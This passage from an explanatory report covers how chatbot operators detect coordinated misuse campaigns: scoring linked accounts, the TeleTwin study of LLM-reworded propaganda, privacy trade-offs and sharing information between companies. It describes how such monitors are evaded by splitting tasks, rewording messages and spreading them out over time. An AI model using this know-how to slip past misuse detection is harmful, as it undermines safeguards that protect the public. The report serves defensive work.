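The larger model gained much more, probably because the task requires noticing how separate questions fit together. But an AUC of 0.86 is still far from reliable. If the scores of harmful and harmless users followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC would catch about 21% of harmful users at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, compared with 6% at an AUC of 0.71. These percentages are illustrative and don't come from the study. As in the earlier calculation for filters, most alarms would also be false if harmful users were rare.

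The test favoured the defence in one respect, because Brown and colleagues trained the message-scoring classifier on the same kinds of attack it later had to detect. Dividing a task into smaller parts weakens the monitor.

The monitor also relies on the operator knowing which messages come from the same person. An operator could store one set of messages for each group of linked accounts, which would help against networks, but a wrong link would then do more damage. If the software treated the 8,000 accounts at the university address as a single user, it would store the 30 most alarming messages that any of them had ever sent, which together could easily look like a plot.

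Better scores for individual messages should help. For example, the monitor's first step could use Claude's safety ratings of its own conversations. An operator would need to test that combination separately, because a model that rates single conversations well can still miss a series that is harmful as a whole.

### When AI rewords every message

Ichikawa and colleagues could find hundreds of thousands of accounts because those accounts repeated themselves. But a language model can easily reword or translate each message. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how this affects detection. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts from March to August 2025. They then added campaigns that a language model had written, so they knew exactly which messages a detector should find.

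Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or closely timed posts failed once a campaign reworded its messages, left out the links or spread the messages out over time. Semantic matching converts each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looks for messages with similar lists. It found loud campaigns, even across languages, but missed quiet ones.

Semantic matching has trouble detecting quiet campaigns because many unconnected people discuss the same events in similar terms, so a few extra messages with the same meaning don't stand out. The problem was extreme when Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulation where AI agents wrote all the ordinary messages. These messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, and every detector failed. Real chatbot traffic is probably far more varied than that simulation. But if many honest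 users use software to write their questions, their messages will become more alike and campaigns will be harder to find.

The rate of false positives also differed between channels with different political views. A chatbot's operator could make the same mistake if it treated everyone who repeated a movement's slogans as part of a network. The operator should measure false positives separately for different groups and languages before using such a detector to close accounts.

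The study used Telegram posts, not questions to a chatbot, so its results don't show how many campaigns an operator would miss. An operator also has information that the researchers lacked, such as payment details and internet addresses, which rewording doesn't change. Text matching is still worth using because it takes little computing power and catches careless groups, as the X accounts show. But finding no repeated text does little to rule out a careful group.

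### What monitoring reveals about users

Each detection method needs different information about users. An alarm for sudden rises needs only hourly totals, so the operator doesn't have to keep anyone's messages. Linking accounts requires data on cards, addresses and devices, and can reveal who lives or works together. The stateful monitor is the most intrusive because it keeps messages. The 30 it ranks as most suspicious could include a person's questions about drugs, violence or an abusive partner.

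Such monitoring can uncover a lot of private information, as it did in Anthropic's investigation. Requests that Chinese companies had relayed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. One person, who Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records about a single individual. Another exposed working passwords for several companies' systems. Both thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi and had no reason to know that Anthropic might see their data. Anthropic rightly criticised the relaying, but its staff learned enough from the conversations to describe them in a public report.

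An operator can intrude less on users' privacy by starting with the least revealing data. Software can compare account features first, then check messages only from clusters of accounts that behave alike. Staff can read a small sample of messages before closing a large cluster of accounts. The operator also has to decide how long to keep records. Deleting them after a week protects users, but would hide the links between accounts that a group uses only a few times a month. One compromise is to keep account features, in coded form, for longer than messages.

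People also need a way to challenge a decision. Someone whose account is closed for sending dangerous questions can explain why they asked them, but a student linked to a coordinated network through a shared university connection may not know what they are accused of. The operator could tell the student that the connection caused the problem, without revealing every signal, and offer another way to prove that the account is genuine.

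### Sharing information between companies

A single company may see only part of a campaign, because proxy services spread their requests across Anthropic's own service and outside cloud platforms, and groups often use several chatbots. In 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it had previously disrupted the same group that Anthropic had recently reported, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

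Better defences at one company can also send attackers to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because Zhipu's staff thought those two models had weaker safeguards. A warning from Anthropic could have helped the other company prepare.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been working together against unauthorised copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*). OpenAI sent its findings about the July campaign to the forum and to government channels, and warned that other companies' models could have the same vulnerability.

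Companies can share a description of a flaw without identifying anyone. The outside researchers reported the weakness in hidden reasoning to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and afterwards could no longer carry out the same attacks. Sharing descriptions of flaws is also the most useful kind of sharing against trolls, because the people involved change, but a prompt that works on one chatbot often works on others.

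Sharing information about accounts carries more risk. A company could send others a coded list of suspicious cards or addresses, so that they could look for matches without seeing the originals. The coding needs a secret key, because otherwise someone could try every possible card number until one matched. Even with a key, one company's mistake could spread to others. If a university's address appeared on a shared list, thousands of students might lose access to several chatbots on the same day, and the companies might not know where the error began. A company that receives a list should check its own records for signs of misuse before closing any accounts, and should be able to send a correction to everyone who received the list.
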